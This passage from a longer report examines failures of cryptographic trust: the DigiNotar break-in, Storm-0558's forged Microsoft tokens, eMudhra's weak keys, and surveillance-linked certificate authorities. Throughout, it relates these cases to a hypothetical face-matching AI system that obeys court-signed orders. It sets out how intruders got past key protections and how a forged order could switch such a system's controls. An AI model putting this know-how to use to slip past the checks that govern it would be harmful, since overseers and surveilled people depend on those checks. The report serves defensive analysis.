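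The foreign banks in Libya refused to deal with the new board and waited for a settlement. The wait did harm, since food prices in western Libya rose by 4.2% in August and 3.5% in September, but the money stayed where it was. A cloud company that refused orders from both directors would leave the system running as before, which here means matching faces. Its designers therefore have to choose in advance what it should do while nobody has recognised authority over it. Shutting down would protect people from surveillance under a disputed government, but it would also let either side switch the system off by starting a dispute.

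## Forensic reports on broken and badly made keys

Keys can fail even when everyone agrees who owns them. In 2011 an intruder used a Dutch company's keys to sign false certificates, and in 2023 a group linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read American officials' email. In October 2026 a researcher showed that the Indian company eMudhra had made keys that anybody could work out.

### The break-in at DigiNotar

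DigiNotar began in 1998 as a collaboration of Dutch notaries, and by 2011 browsers worldwide trusted its certificates. It kept its signing keys in a hardware security module, in a room guarded by a hand scanner, a PIN pad and interlocking doors, but an intruder got in over the network.

DigiNotar hired the Dutch security company Fox-IT on 30 August 2011, and the Dutch state published Fox-IT's interim report six days later. The final report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), drew on disk copies from 265 systems. It traced the break-in to 17 June 2011, when the intruder took over two public web servers running outdated software with known flaws. A settings file on one of them contained the password for a database in the office network, and the firewall let the connection through. From there the intruder collected more passwords, including an administrator password that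 was easy to guess by brute force, and disguised remote-control sessions as ordinary encrypted web traffic.

On 1 July the intruder reached the secure network, which had no direct connection to the internet, and soon had administrator rights over the group of machines that included all the CA servers. Those rights were not enough to issue a certificate, because the private keys worked only inside the security module, and only after an employee had activated them with a smartcard and a PIN. But many of the keys were active all the time, because the servers used them to sign new revocation lists automatically. The intruder could therefore use a hacked server to get signatures from the module without extracting the keys. After about a week of failed attempts, the intruder issued the first false certificate on 10 July.

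The investigators could clear only the set of keys that DigiNotar used for retail card payments. The smartcard for those keys had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout. ICANN's root key, which staff use only at ceremonies a few times a year, is much less exposed to this kind of attack than a key used for signing every day.

Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 false DigiNotar certificates, 446 from one server and 85 from another. They covered 53 names, including Google, Facebook, Skype, the CIA and several rival certificate authorities. The true number may be higher, because DigiNotar stored its logs on servers that the intruder controlled, and someone had deleted records from them. The security module lost its logs whenever it was switched off, and it had been switched off before Fox-IT arrived. For 198 of the 531, the investigators found a log entry but no certificate. The extent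 of the break-in is also slightly unclear, since all eight CA servers were compromised according to the report's summary, but only six appear in its list of affected machines.

### Six weeks of silence

DigiNotar had an automatic test that compared its issued certificates with its office records. The test had stopped working. Staff repaired it on 19 July, and it exposed false certificates the same day. They revoked the ones they could find and called in a security firm. On 28 July they discovered that someone in Iran had checked whether one of the false certificates was still valid. By the end of the month the company believed it had contained the problem, and it had not told the public.

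It had missed a certificate for *.google.com, which covers Gmail and Google's other services. The only trace of its serial number on DigiNotar's servers was in a deleted database file. From 4 August attackers used this certificate on a large scale to pose as Google in man-in-the-middle attacks. In such an attack, the victim's browser connects to the attacker's machine, accepts the certificate as genuine and exposes passwords and mail. The attackers probably diverted the traffic by planting false addresses in the servers that look up website names.

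Browsers checked with DigiNotar whether the certificate was still valid. Its status server returned "good" about 654,000 times, to 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The server had no record of the certificate, and the standard at the time specified that response for unknown serial numbers. The number of people affected is uncertain, because several users can share one address and some old browsers never checked.

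The attack became public on 28 August, when a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google help forum about a certificate warning he had seen in Chrome. Chrome runs an extra check on certificates for Google's sites, so it rejected one that other browsers accepted. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next evening, almost six weeks after it had found the first false ones. The mass attack had started 16 days after that first discovery, so an announcement in July would have given browser makers time to block DigiNotar before most of the victims connected. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, the company set its status server to treat every certificate missing from the office records as revoked.

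The intruder had left a boastful message in a script on one of the servers. The message included a Persian phrase also found after a break-in that March at Comodo, another certificate authority. The intruder also once forgot to use a relay and connected directly from an Iranian internet line. Fox-IT gave the details to the police, but in its public report it did not name a culprit or establish whether the Iranian government was involved.

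### Why the Dutch state was exposed

DigiNotar also held an intermediate certificate under the Dutch state's root, much as the judicial certificate office does in the court example. Dutch authorities used the certificates issued under it for citizens' logins and for registering vehicles and real estate. DigiNotar issued these certificates from the same server as its "qualified" certificates, which gave an electronic signature the legal force of a handwritten one.

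The intruder had been on that server. Its log had an eight-hour gap on 2 July, and two of its serial numbers matched no known certificate. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found no false government certificate, but they could not rule one out because of these problems in the log. The intruder might even have copied genuine certificates and changed only the key, keeping the same serial numbers and dates, so a certificate dated years before the break-in was no safer than a new one.

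Google added the serial numbers of the known false certificates to Chrome's block list on 31 August. Two days later DigiNotar told the government's computer emergency team that the intruder had breached the server. On 3 September the government publicly withdrew its trust in the company, and a director acting for the state took over its operations. Most browser makers that still trusted DigiNotar dropped it after this announcement. The telecoms regulator ended DigiNotar's registration on 14 September, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

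The government certificates were not revoked until 28 September, 25 days after the state had disowned DigiNotar, presumably because the state's own services depended on them. The tax administration's certificates stayed in use even after most of DigiNotar's others were gone in November, because the tax authorities took extra precautions and accepted the remaining risk. Investigators could not copy two of DigiNotar's systems because the systems performed a critical function for the tax administration and could not be shut down.

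A break-in at the judicial certificate office would create the same dilemma. The safest technical response would be to revoke every court's certificate, but then no court could order the ministry's cameras to stop until it had a new one.

### A Microsoft key outside its proper scope

Storm-0558 is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that several investigators have linked to the Chinese government. In May and June 2023 the group read email belonging to the US commerce secretary, the American ambassador in Beijing and hundreds of other people. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), written by a panel of US officials and industry experts, counts 22 affected organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

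When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, the company's identity system signs a token, a short message confirming who the user is. The mail server checks the signature and opens the mailbox. Microsoft kept one set of signing keys for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail, and another for companies and governments. The hacking group Storm-0558 had a consumer key from 2016 and could use it to sign tokens in anyone's name.

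Microsoft had planned to retire this key in March 2021. But it still replaced consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether after the procedure contributed to a major outage that year. It had no alarm to warn staff that an old key was still active.

A consumer key should have opened only consumer mailboxes. But Microsoft had published its valid consumer and business keys in one place, as customers had asked, without adequately updating its token-checking software to distinguish them. Its business mail servers therefore accepted tokens signed with the consumer key. The signatures were mathematically correct, but the servers did not check whether the key had authority over the mailbox. This flaw gave Storm-0558 access to essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

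In the court example, the fifth step of the check guards against this mistake by confirming that a certificate covers the right kind of order. Engineers could easily lose that step by merging the key lists of several courts without recording what each key may sign. Someone with a clerk's key for parking fines could then lift a ban on surveillance.

### How the State Department noticed

The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June, a month after the first known access. Its security staff had written an alarm rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to detect unusual programs reading mailboxes. The rule depended on a detailed log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. The Commerce Department, which had no such licence, learned of the intrusion from Microsoft a week later. It couldn't look up what had already happened in its mailboxes because Microsoft had not kept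 the data.

Microsoft first assumed that the group had stolen passwords or tokens from users' devices, and British investigators spent two days collecting iPhones and iPads on that theory. The Cyber Safety Review Board's report says that Microsoft realised on 26 June that someone was forging tokens, but also that it disabled the key on 24 June. The report does not explain why the key was disabled first. Disabling it seems to have worked, since Storm-0558 almost immediately went back to sending deceptive emails to regain access. Microsoft's own system no longer signed anything with the disabled key, so investigators could attribute every token that carried its signature to the intruders.

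Nobody has established how Storm-0558 obtained the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including one in which a quantum computer broke the cryptography. In September 2023 it published a more likely explanation, in which a signing system had crashed in 2021, the automatic snapshot of its memory had contained the key, and staff had moved the snapshot to a network where the group had taken over an engineer's account. Microsoft soon realised that it had never found a snapshot containing the key. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board this in November 2023 but did not correct the published explanation until March 2024, after repeated questions. If the theft happened in 2021, the group may have had the key for two years before anyone noticed its use. It may also have taken other keys.

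The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion, and it pointed to competitors with better protection. Google, for example, records most login tokens in a database when it issues them, so a forged token fails even with a valid signature because it has no entry. A system that obeys courts could look up each order in the court's own register. An attacker would then need to falsify the register as well as steal the key. However, whoever runs the register could block a genuine order by leaving it out.

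### eMudhra's recoverable keys

In April 2025 eMudhra created eight intermediate certificates with incorrectly generated keys. A private key must come from a random choice that no outsider can guess, because the public key is visible to everyone. According to the disclosure site *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), anyone who understood the flaw could compute the private keys from the certificates themselves, without breaking into eMudhra's systems. A person with one of those keys could issue a certificate for any website.

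On 17 October 2026, a researcher named Wayne sent the main browser and operating-system makers the message "We have a problem here - Wayne". He signed it with all eight private keys, which proved that he had them.

eMudhra admitted that the researcher was right and blamed a script error. It revoked the certificates within 14 hours of confirming the problem, by its own account, and said that the eight intermediates had never issued a publicly trusted certificate to a customer. If so, blocking them cost hardly anyone anything, unlike the Dutch government certificates. Firefox and Chrome blocked them on the day of the report, Apple's devices followed on 19 October and Microsoft's platforms on 20 October.

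These companies can send their users a list of revoked intermediates without a full software update. Many other programs never check such lists and keep trusting a bad certificate until someone changes their code or their root store. The maintainers of these programs heard about the flaw on 19 October. By the next day there were corrected versions for Ubuntu and Debian Linux, the programming language Go, the JavaScript system Node.js and certifi, the list of trusted roots that many Python programs use. Fixes for the FreeBSD operating system's list of roots and for Bun, another JavaScript system, were still pending. Arghire (2026), in *Browsers Block eMudhra Intermediate CAs Over Recoverable Private Keys*, described the blocking as still under way on 21 October.

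A corrected version protects only machines whose owners install it. Many AI agents are Python or Node.js programs, so they depend on these slower repairs more than people using ordinary browsers do.

Distrusting eMudhra's root would not always have been enough either, because the certificate authority Sectigo had cross-signed some of the intermediates, issuing its own certificates for the same keys. Software could therefore accept a forged certificate through a Sectigo root, even though Sectigo's own keys were sound.

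It is very unlikely that anyone used the flaw to attack users of the main browsers in the 18 months before Wayne's report. Those browsers accept a new website certificate only if it appears in a transparency log, a public record of issued certificates, and the logs contained none from these intermediates. Many other programs do not require a log entry, and *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* does not establish whether anyone used the flaw against them.

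eMudhra's procedures had shown an earlier sign of trouble. According to an incident report in Mozilla's bug tracker, Sectigo complained in June 2025 about invalid signatures on revocation lists, and its first message to eMudhra's reporting address went unanswered. A companion report at Mozilla apparently describes the same fault, a wrong key setting that affected the lists of six new intermediates. This mistake was different from generating weak keys, and no evidence connects the two. Still, an outsider had found a fault involving new intermediates within about two months of the faulty keys' creation, and the keys remained for another 16 months.

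### Who found the failures and who could repair them

| | DigiNotar | Storm-0558 | eMudhra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Intruder made hacked servers sign with active keys | Stolen key, which mail servers accepted outside its scope | Script error that produced weak keys |
| Time to discovery | 32 days after the break-in; 49 days for the Google certificate | About a month after first known use; unknown since the theft | About 18 months |
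| Discovered by | DigiNotar's own test, then a Gmail user in Iran | US State Department | Outside researcher |
| Repair depended on | DigiNotar for certificates it knew of, browser makers for the rest | Microsoft | Browser and system makers, and the maintainers of many other programs |

DigiNotar found its own break-in, but outsiders found its most harmful certificate, as well as the forged Microsoft tokens and the weak eMudhra keys. They could do so because they did not have to rely on the failing company's assurances. Chrome had its own rule about Google's certificates, the State Department had its log, and Wayne needed only the published certificates. Browsers that checked the Google certificate with DigiNotar itself got the wrong answer hundreds of thousands of times.

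Microsoft could end its problem within days because it ran both the signing system and the mail servers. Its customers could not have repaired anything themselves, and most could not tell that they had been robbed. In the eMudhra case, dozens of organisations shared the power to make repairs. No single one could have kept the bad certificates in use everywhere or removed them everywhere.

The ministry's face-matching system is closer to the Microsoft case, since one organisation runs the verifier and can see which orders it accepts. The State Department had strong reason to look for intruders in its own mailboxes, but if someone forged a court order lifting the ban on the cameras, the ministry would welcome it and have little reason to question it. The court would object if it found out, but for that it would need its own view of the orders the system had accepted, from a source the ministry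 could not edit.

### What undetected failures would look like

We know about all three failures because someone detected them, so they can't show how often keys fail. They probably also overrepresent careless attackers. DigiNotar's intruder put boasts into certificates and issued false ones for the CIA and Mossad. The investigators identified the 531 false certificates by their odd names and accepted that they could have missed others with ordinary names. Storm-0558 had used better-hidden networks in the past, but Microsoft believes that an earlier disruption had forced it to use simpler equipment that was easier to identify. Someone who worked out an eMudhra key in 2025 and used it once, against a program that ignores the transparency logs, might have left no evidence.

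These investigations also depended on the intruder acting differently from the rightful owner. DigiNotar's test looked for certificates missing from the office records. If a director had ordered staff to issue a false certificate through the normal procedure, with the right smartcard and a proper entry in the records, the test would have found no mismatch.

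## Inquiries into certificate authorities with ties to surveillance

A government that can give orders to a certificate authority can have the authority's staff issue false certificates, without breaking into it. Browser makers have had to deal with several authorities linked to governments or surveillance companies. They found false certificates from authorities in France and China but none from DarkMatter or TrustCor, so they had to decide whether those two companies' connections were reason enough to stop trusting them.

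### Certificates by court order

In 2010, Soghoian and Stamm argued in *Certified Lies* that a government with legal power over a certificate authority could order it to skip the identity check and certify a government key as Google's. Browsers would accept the false certificate because they accepted any trusted authority's certificate for any website, and Microsoft alone trusted 264 root authorities. The government could also demand an intermediate certificate and use it to make unlimited false certificates without the authority's knowledge.

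Some governments have their own trusted certificate authority, but Soghoian and Stamm thought they would avoid using it to issue false certificates. A certificate carries its issuer's signature, so anyone with a copy of a false one could prove which government had made it.

The method is most useful to a state that has power over a certificate authority but not over the service it wants to read. American police who want a customer's records from an American bank can order the bank to hand them over. Finnish authorities who want to read an American visitor's Gmail cannot order Google to do the same, but they could order a Finnish certificate authority to help them. Soghoian and Stamm wrote a Firefox add-on that warned users when a site's certificate suddenly came from a different country. It would detect the Finnish interception, but not one by an American authority against a Chinese bank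 that already bought its certificates in America. It also would not help in the court example, because the ministry and every issuer are in the same country.

They admitted that they had no direct evidence of such an attack. They relied mainly on marketing material from Packet Forensics, an Arizona company that had a stand at a surveillance-industry conference in October 2009. The company advertised a small device for intercepting encrypted traffic and said customers could load it with a genuine key, obtained "potentially by court order", or with "look-alike" keys of their own. Its spokesman, Ray Saulino, first told a journalist that the device didn't work as advertised and that nobody used it. A day later he said the technology was nothing special and was meant for law enforcement.

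The brochure is good evidence that someone expected police forces to want such a device, but it does little to show that any certificate authority had cooperated. A key obtained by court order could have been the website's own, and a look-alike could have been a certificate that no browser trusted, aimed at people who click through warnings. Soghoian and Stamm also doubted that an American court could lawfully order a certificate authority to cooperate, since that would force the company to lie about someone's identity.

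### False certificates from France and China

In December 2013, Google discovered certificates it had not requested for several of its domains. They chained to the root certificate of ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency. The French Treasury had an intermediate certificate under that root, and someone had used it in a commercial device that inspected encrypted traffic on a private network. Google reported that the network's users knew about the inspection, and ANSSI blamed human error.

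This was apparently an office monitoring its own network, not a spying operation. But the Treasury's key could have signed a certificate for any website, and browsers everywhere would have accepted it. Google responded by having Chrome accept the French root only for the domains of France and its overseas territories.

In March 2015 Google found more false certificates for its domains. They came from MCS Holdings, an Egyptian company with an intermediate certificate from CNNIC, the Chinese state body that manages the .cn domain. CNNIC told Google that MCS had agreed to issue certificates only for domains it had registered. MCS had instead put the certificate's private key in an intercepting device, which made certificates for whatever sites its users visited. MCS called this a mistake during a laboratory test.

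Google's products stopped trusting CNNIC's root, and Firefox stopped accepting new certificates issued under it. CNNIC called Google's decision "unacceptable and unintelligible". CNNIC had lost trust because a customer misused a key, but it had given that customer the power to impersonate any website, with only a contract limiting how the customer used it.

### DarkMatter

In December 2017, DarkMatter, a cybersecurity company in the United Arab Emirates, asked Mozilla to add four roots to Firefox's root store. Browsers already accepted DarkMatter's certificates because another authority, QuoVadis, had signed its intermediate certificates. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, pointed this out when it asked Mozilla to refuse the request, according to Feisty Duck's *DarkMatter from the United Arab Emirates operates a certificate authority*.

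The objections followed a Reuters investigation in early 2019. Former staff said DarkMatter had taken over a hacking operation for the Emirati state in 2016, and that it had spied on Americans. Its targets also included the wife of Ahmed Mansoor, a jailed Emirati. DarkMatter's chief executive denied such allegations.

*DarkMatter Concerns* (Thayer, 2019) opened a public discussion of DarkMatter in February 2019. In July, Wayne Thayer, who was in charge of Mozilla's policy on certificate authorities, recommended refusing DarkMatter's four roots and blocking its six existing intermediates. He had no direct evidence that DarkMatter had misused a certificate, but he thought misuse was likely. Four articles from reputable outlets, published over several years, had persuaded him that the spying allegations were credible. DarkMatter said its certificate business was separate and was moving to a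 company called DigitalTrust, but Thayer did not believe the two companies could act independently because Faisal Al Bannai controlled both.

DigitalTrust replied the next day that it had passed audits covering 508 controls for three years running, and that Mozilla was disregarding them because of a single press report, although Thayer had cited four. It demanded that Mozilla reverse the decision or apply the same test to every authority that worked closely with a government. It also objected that the UAE would now have to rely on another country or a commercial company to protect its citizens online.

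The appeal also alleged a conflict of interest. Mozilla earned more than 90% of its revenue from search-engine companies, which DigitalTrust argued had a stake in the certificate business. Rescorla (2020), in *Top Level Module Committee Response to Dark Matter Root Inclusion Request Appeal*, rejected the charge on behalf of a Mozilla technical committee, which found the supposed conflict "tenuous at best". The committee also said that audits were "a floor, not a ceiling", and that the legal separation of two companies did not settle whether misconduct at one cast doubt on the other. It did not address the antitrust complaint, which it considered outside its competence.

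DigitalTrust had appealed to Mozilla's board, but the committee handled the case and would overturn Thayer's decision only if he had been clearly wrong or the process badly flawed. Mozilla's policy let it remove any certificate "at any time and for any reason", so DigitalTrust had few grounds for appeal.

As an alternative, Mozilla offered to let DigitalTrust sell certificates under an established authority, as long as that authority kept the private keys and checked who owned each domain. The UAE would then have a local supplier, but the supplier could not sign anything itself.

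In 2021, three former American intelligence and military personnel agreed to pay about $1.7 million to settle a US criminal case over hacking work for an Emirati company, which press reports identified as DarkMatter. The settlement supports the spying allegations but does not show whether DarkMatter ever misused a certificate.

### TrustCor

TrustCor was a small certificate authority registered in Panama, and the main browsers trusted its roots. Joel Reardon of the University of Calgary had been investigating Measurement Systems, another Panamanian company, whose software component secretly tracked users of Android apps. In *concerns about Trustcor*, a message to Mozilla's public policy forum, Reardon (2022) described connections between the two companies. They had registered within a month of each other, with identical lists of corporate officers. Vostrom Holdings, which also did business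 as Packet Forensics, had registered web domains for both. The name Raymond Saulino appeared in the filings of Measurement Systems and of a holding company with the same name as one of TrustCor's officers.

Packet Forensics had sold interception services to US government agencies for more than a decade, according to a press report quoted in *An Untrustworthy TLS Certificate in Browsers* (Schneier, 2022). The company had advertised a device for loading keys obtained by court order, and it seemed to have links to a certificate authority that could make browsers accept such keys. Reardon acknowledged that there might be an innocent explanation and stressed that he had found no bad certificate.

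His colleague Serge Egelman, of the University of California, Berkeley, found firmer evidence in TrustCor's email service, MsgSafe. An early test version of its Android app contained the tracking component, and this was the only copy of the component the researchers had seen with undisguised code. Another participant in the forum tested MsgSafe's claim that it could not read its users' mail. He reset his password through a recovery address and could still open his old messages, so the service must have been able to decrypt them.

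Google and Apple also raised questions about TrustCor. Its auditor did not audit any other publicly trusted authority, and the address given for TrustCor's Canadian headquarters appeared to be a row of shops that included a UPS branch. None of this broke a rule about certificates, and Google found no sign of false certificates.

Rachel McPherson, a TrustCor vice-president, replied on 8 November that TrustCor "for certain" had no officers in common with the other companies. Ten days later she said that TrustCor and Measurement Systems had shared a group of investors until 2021, and that TrustCor's employees had not known this until recently. She also said that ownership was passing to the employees and that an agreement had always kept investors away from the certificate business. According to her, a contract developer had put the tracking component in the test app, which few people had installed.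 She said she had watched the installation of TrustCor's keys and could vouch for their safe handling.

Mozilla announced on 30 November that Firefox would reject any certificate TrustCor issued after that day but would accept older ones until they expired. Mozilla treated the shared officers and the tracking component as undisputed, and considered it unacceptable for a certificate authority to be so closely tied to a distributor of malware, though it said it had no evidence of false certificates. Chrome stopped accepting any TrustCor certificates in the spring of 2023. Microsoft had set its cut-off at 1 November without notice. By McPherson's count, this affected more than 1,200 customers who had bought certificates in good faith since that date.

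The lack of proof is more informative for website certificates than for other kinds, because Chrome already required a transparency-log entry for them and Reardon had searched those logs. Firefox did not add the requirement until 2025, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q1* (2025), so a false certificate used only against Firefox users might not have appeared in the logs. Reardon knew of no comparable public record for certificates used to sign email and software.

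Egelman also raised the possibility, which he labelled as speculation, that someone had copied TrustCor's private keys when the company was founded and that its later staff never knew. McPherson found the suggestion insulting. Neither her account nor a clean audit could completely rule out such copying, but the same is true of every certificate authority, so the possibility is a poor reason to single one out.

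### Whether suspicion is enough

If browser makers wait for proof that a certificate authority has helped with surveillance, users may be harmed before the proof appears. The false Google certificate from DigiNotar was in use for weeks before a user in Iran noticed, and an authority that cooperated with surveillance could choose its targets more carefully. When Google explained its decision on TrustCor, it also put the burden of proof on the authority, saying the discussion had not shown why continued trust was justified.

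The main objection is that there is no obvious limit to which authorities could come under suspicion. McPherson pointed out that some trusted authorities belonged to governments or defence companies, and that browsers had kept CNNIC for years despite China's record of censorship. Matthew Hardeman, a participant in the forum, noted that large investment funds probably owned parts of some authorities as well as less reputable businesses. When Mozilla drafted a list of warning signs, Jeremy Rowley called the approach dangerous in the thread *DRAFT: Root Inclusion Considerations* (2023) and asked whether an authority that refused Russian customers would count as a censor.

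Mozilla's explanations were not entirely consistent either. In 2019 Thayer told DarkMatter that Mozilla no longer weighed an authority's benefits against its risks and considered only the risks to users. In 2022 Mozilla said that it was weighing both, and it counted MsgSafe's failings against TrustCor's claim to be useful. TrustCor would probably have failed either test, but an authority could hardly have known in advance which one applied.

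One contributor to *Distrust DarkMatter Intermediate CAs*, a discussion in the Tor Project's bug tracker, thought that distrusting a single intermediate CA was probably pointless because a company could fairly easily get another under a different name.

On balance, the browser makers had good reason to act in both cases. The evidence against TrustCor was stronger because much of it came from the company's own software and admissions. A mistake would also have done limited harm to the public, because a website that loses its certificate authority can switch to another, usually within a day.

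The courts in the face-matching example have no such choice, because a single judicial certificate office serves them all. A rule that allowed the office to be removed on suspicion would benefit the ministry, which could raise the suspicion itself.

### Kazakhstan's do-it-yourself root

A state without a trusted certificate authority can try to install its own root on people's devices. On 17 July 2019, internet providers in Kazakhstan told customers by text message to install a government root certificate. Anyone who installed it would see no warning when the state intercepted an encrypted connection.

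Sundara Raman, Evdokimov and colleagues (2020) measured the interception that followed in *Investigating Large Scale HTTPS Interception in Kazakhstan*. From North America, they opened encrypted connections to 6,736 servers in the country, naming a well-known site, such as Facebook, in the opening message. If interception equipment on the route reacted to the name, it returned a certificate from the government's root. They also tested from rented servers and volunteers' measuring devices inside Kazakhstan.

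The interception equipment affected 7.0% of the servers when tested from abroad and 24% when tested from inside the country. Every affected route ran through the network of Kazakhtelecom, the national operator, and 95% of the interceptions took place at two network addresses. Of the 10,000 most popular domains, only 37 triggered interception. Twenty belonged to Google and seven to Facebook, and most of the others the study named were social networks. This suggests surveillance more than the security purpose the government claimed. Because the study counted servers, it cannot show how many users had their messages read.

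The interception stopped on 7 August, after 21 days with one four-day break. Firefox and Chrome blocked the root two weeks later, so their block could not have ended it, although browser makers often get the credit. The block prevented the government from using the root again but came too late to help anyone already affected.

Sundara Raman (2021) reported that Kazakhstan's government tried again with a new root certificate on 6 December 2020, targeting the same domains on a slightly larger scale. *Kazakhstan*, a later report from OONI, a group that measures internet censorship, documents further attacks of this type. Blocking one root does not stop a state from making another. Russia has also introduced a state root.

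Roots installed on users' own machines are a wider problem. *Rusted Anchors* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found a "massive and dynamic" population of these roots outside the browser makers' lists. Many of the roots had weak keys.

### The name on the certificate

Reardon discovered TrustCor's connections by chance while investigating a different company. A certificate names its issuer but doesn't show who owns the issuer or who has copies of its key. Even the issuer's name is often wrong, which *What's in a Name?* (Ma, Mason and colleagues, 2021) attributes to loose naming rules, changes of ownership, and certificates that last for many years. When one company buys another's root, the old name stays on the certificate until the certificate expires.

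Researchers built a system called Fides, which groups certificates by signs that the same organisation operates them, whatever names they carry. They used it to correct the recorded operator of 241 CA certificates and to identify the operator of 651 more that existing records did not cover. Fides can reveal who runs a CA's machines, but it would not have revealed TrustCor's shared investors, because a change of shareholders need not alter how those machines behave.

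Disclosure rules can fill part of that gap. Hardeman wanted the managers of each authority to declare in person who controlled it and report any change, or be barred from the business. Version 3.1 of Mozilla's policy tightened requirements on transparency, documentation and audits, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026). Such rules depend on the authority telling the truth or on someone checking company registers, as Reardon did with Panama's.

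A government that builds an AI system to obey its courts will probably buy at least some of the key management from a contractor. Suppose the contractor that runs the judicial certificate office is sold to the firm that supplies the ministry's face-matching cameras. The office's certificate keeps its name and key, so the verifier's checks all give the same results as before. The courts could object only if someone told them about the sale. A contract that required their consent to any change of ownership would at least oblige the seller to tell them.

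## Rules and disputes over who chooses the trusted roots

Mozilla rejected DarkMatter and dropped TrustCor under a policy it had written itself. Apple, Google and Microsoft have the same power over their own products. Each of the four runs a root program, the office that decides which certificate authorities to add to the organisation's root store and which to remove. All four are American, and none is a public body. The European Union has tried to take part of this power by law, and a similar dispute has begun over who keeps the list of trustworthy AI agents.

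### The root programs

*Certificate Root Stores* (2021) compared the lists of Apple, Microsoft, Mozilla, Google's Android and Ubuntu Linux. Each vendor had its own standards for which organisations to trust, for what purposes, and when to stop trusting them. Ethics, politics and business influenced those standards, and the lists were becoming less alike. A certificate can therefore work on one device and cause a warning on another. Google has since given the Chrome browser its own list, but Apple's policies prevent Chrome from using it on iPhones.

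*How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024) contrasts several ways to choose trusted roots. Mozilla follows a written policy, the Debian Linux project has admitted roots by consensus, and the EU uses legislation. In South Korea, online banking software commonly adds roots to customers' computers.

Many smaller projects copy an existing list of trusted roots instead of making their own. The Python package certifi, for example, repackages Mozilla's. Such a copy contains the certificates but not the conditions Mozilla attaches to them. When Mozilla decided to accept TrustCor's old certificates and reject its new ones, maintainers of plain lists could only keep the root or delete it.

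### The CA/Browser Forum

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities and the companies whose software relies on them, sets the web's minimum rules for issuers. An authority must meet the Forum's Baseline Requirements and pass regular audits before the root programs admit it (Dikshit, Hölzmer and colleagues, 2025, *EU Policies Meet Global Practices*), and it hires the auditor itself.

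To pass, a proposal needs two thirds of the votes cast by issuers and a majority of those cast by browser makers, so either group can block it. But a browser maker that loses a vote can write the same rule into its own root policy. In 2019 the issuers voted down a plan to cut the maximum life of a website certificate to about 13 months. Apple imposed the limit anyway in 2020, and issuers that wanted their certificates to work on iPhones had to comply.

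The two sides mostly cooperate on technical faults. Five days after the researcher Wayne reported eMudhra's recoverable keys, a Forum working group discussed a recent incident of the same kind. Its rules set out quality checks for the older RSA keys, but no explicit check for weak elliptic-curve private keys. They also left a gap where an authority generates a weak key for itself or cross-signs another authority's weak key. Aaron Gable, of the non-profit behind the free issuer Let's Encrypt, warned that a thorough check might be slow. An attacker can search the 2³² smallest private keys in about 2¹⁶ operations, which is easy to do once but may be too much work for an issuer to repeat for every customer. The chair agreed to draft a new rule.

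The Forum can change what every issuer has to do, but each root program decides alone which issuers a browser trusts.

### How Chrome dropped Chunghwa Telecom and NetLock

On 30 May 2025 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom, a Taiwanese telephone company, and NetLock, a Hungarian certificate authority. Google's policy requires each authority to bring Chrome's users more value than risk. The announcement, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025), cites a pattern of compliance failures, unmet promises to improve and a lack of measurable progress after publicly disclosed incidents. Google does not list the incidents there or accuse either company of issuing a false certificate.

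Chrome applied the cut-off through the transparency logs. When an issuer submits a certificate to a log, the log's operator returns a signed timestamp. From version 139, Chrome rejected certificates from the two companies if the earliest timestamp fell after 31 July 2025, and continued to accept older ones. An issuer cannot avoid the cut-off by writing a false date into its own certificate, because Chrome checks the timestamp signed by the log's operator.

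The two months' notice gave websites time to find another issuer. They could also get one more certificate from Chunghwa or NetLock before the deadline and delay switching until it expired. Companies that used the certificates on internal networks could override Chrome's decision by installing the root on their own machines.

Among the issuer names that Google told website owners to look for was 行政院, the Executive Yuan, which is Taiwan's cabinet. A company in California had thus decided that certificates issued in the name of another country's government would no longer work by default in its browser. Google had no quarrel with the cabinet's authority. It doubted the competence of the organisation handling the certificates, and it may well have been right. SC Media quoted Thomas Richards of the security company Black Duck, who thought both issuers had had plenty of time to fix their failures.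 (SC Media also reported that they had left certificates unrevoked while known criminals abused them, a charge that does not appear in Google's announcement.)

Google's announcement mentions no appeal, inside or outside the company. DigitalTrust did get a hearing, but from a committee that Mozilla had appointed. Chunghwa and NetLock could presumably have sued under competition law, but no regulator routinely reviews such decisions. Chrome had withdrawn trust from two other issuers, Entrust and AffirmTrust, the year before (CyberInsider, *Google to drop trust for Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock certificates in Chrome*). Chunghwa kept its place in the CA/Browser Forum, and its representative was still attending meetings in October 2026.

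### Article 45 and the fear of interception

The EU's eIDAS regulation of 2014 created the qualified website authentication certificate (QWAC), which identifies the person or company behind a website. Each member state appoints a supervisory body, which keeps a national list of approved issuers. These issuers must pass an assessment at least every two years. Few websites bought QWACs, and most of those in use served banks and payment companies rather than the open web. Browsers did not have to show the certified name. They had once marked a similar certificate with a green address bar, but all the major browsers had removed such marks by 2020, after disputed studies found that they did little for users.

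In June 2021 the European Commission proposed requiring browsers to recognise QWACs. The dispute intensified in 2023, when a draft from the closed negotiations leaked. More than 500 scientists and several civil-society groups signed an open letter against it. Mozilla (2023) and other companies warned that the wording could force browsers to accept any certificate authority a member state appointed. Google predicted in *Qualified certificates with qualified risks* (2023) that limits on browsers' security requirements could hold back progress for decades.

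Soghoian and Stamm described a weakness in 2010, that any trusted authority can certify any website. *How does Article 45 enable the interception of web traffic?*, a page from the campaign Last Chance for eIDAS, starts from this weakness. If browsers had to trust every issuer on a national list, one dishonest issuer in one member state could impersonate a bank or a mail service anywhere. The critics added that a browser maker who noticed would need that state's supervisor to agree before it could keep the issuer out.

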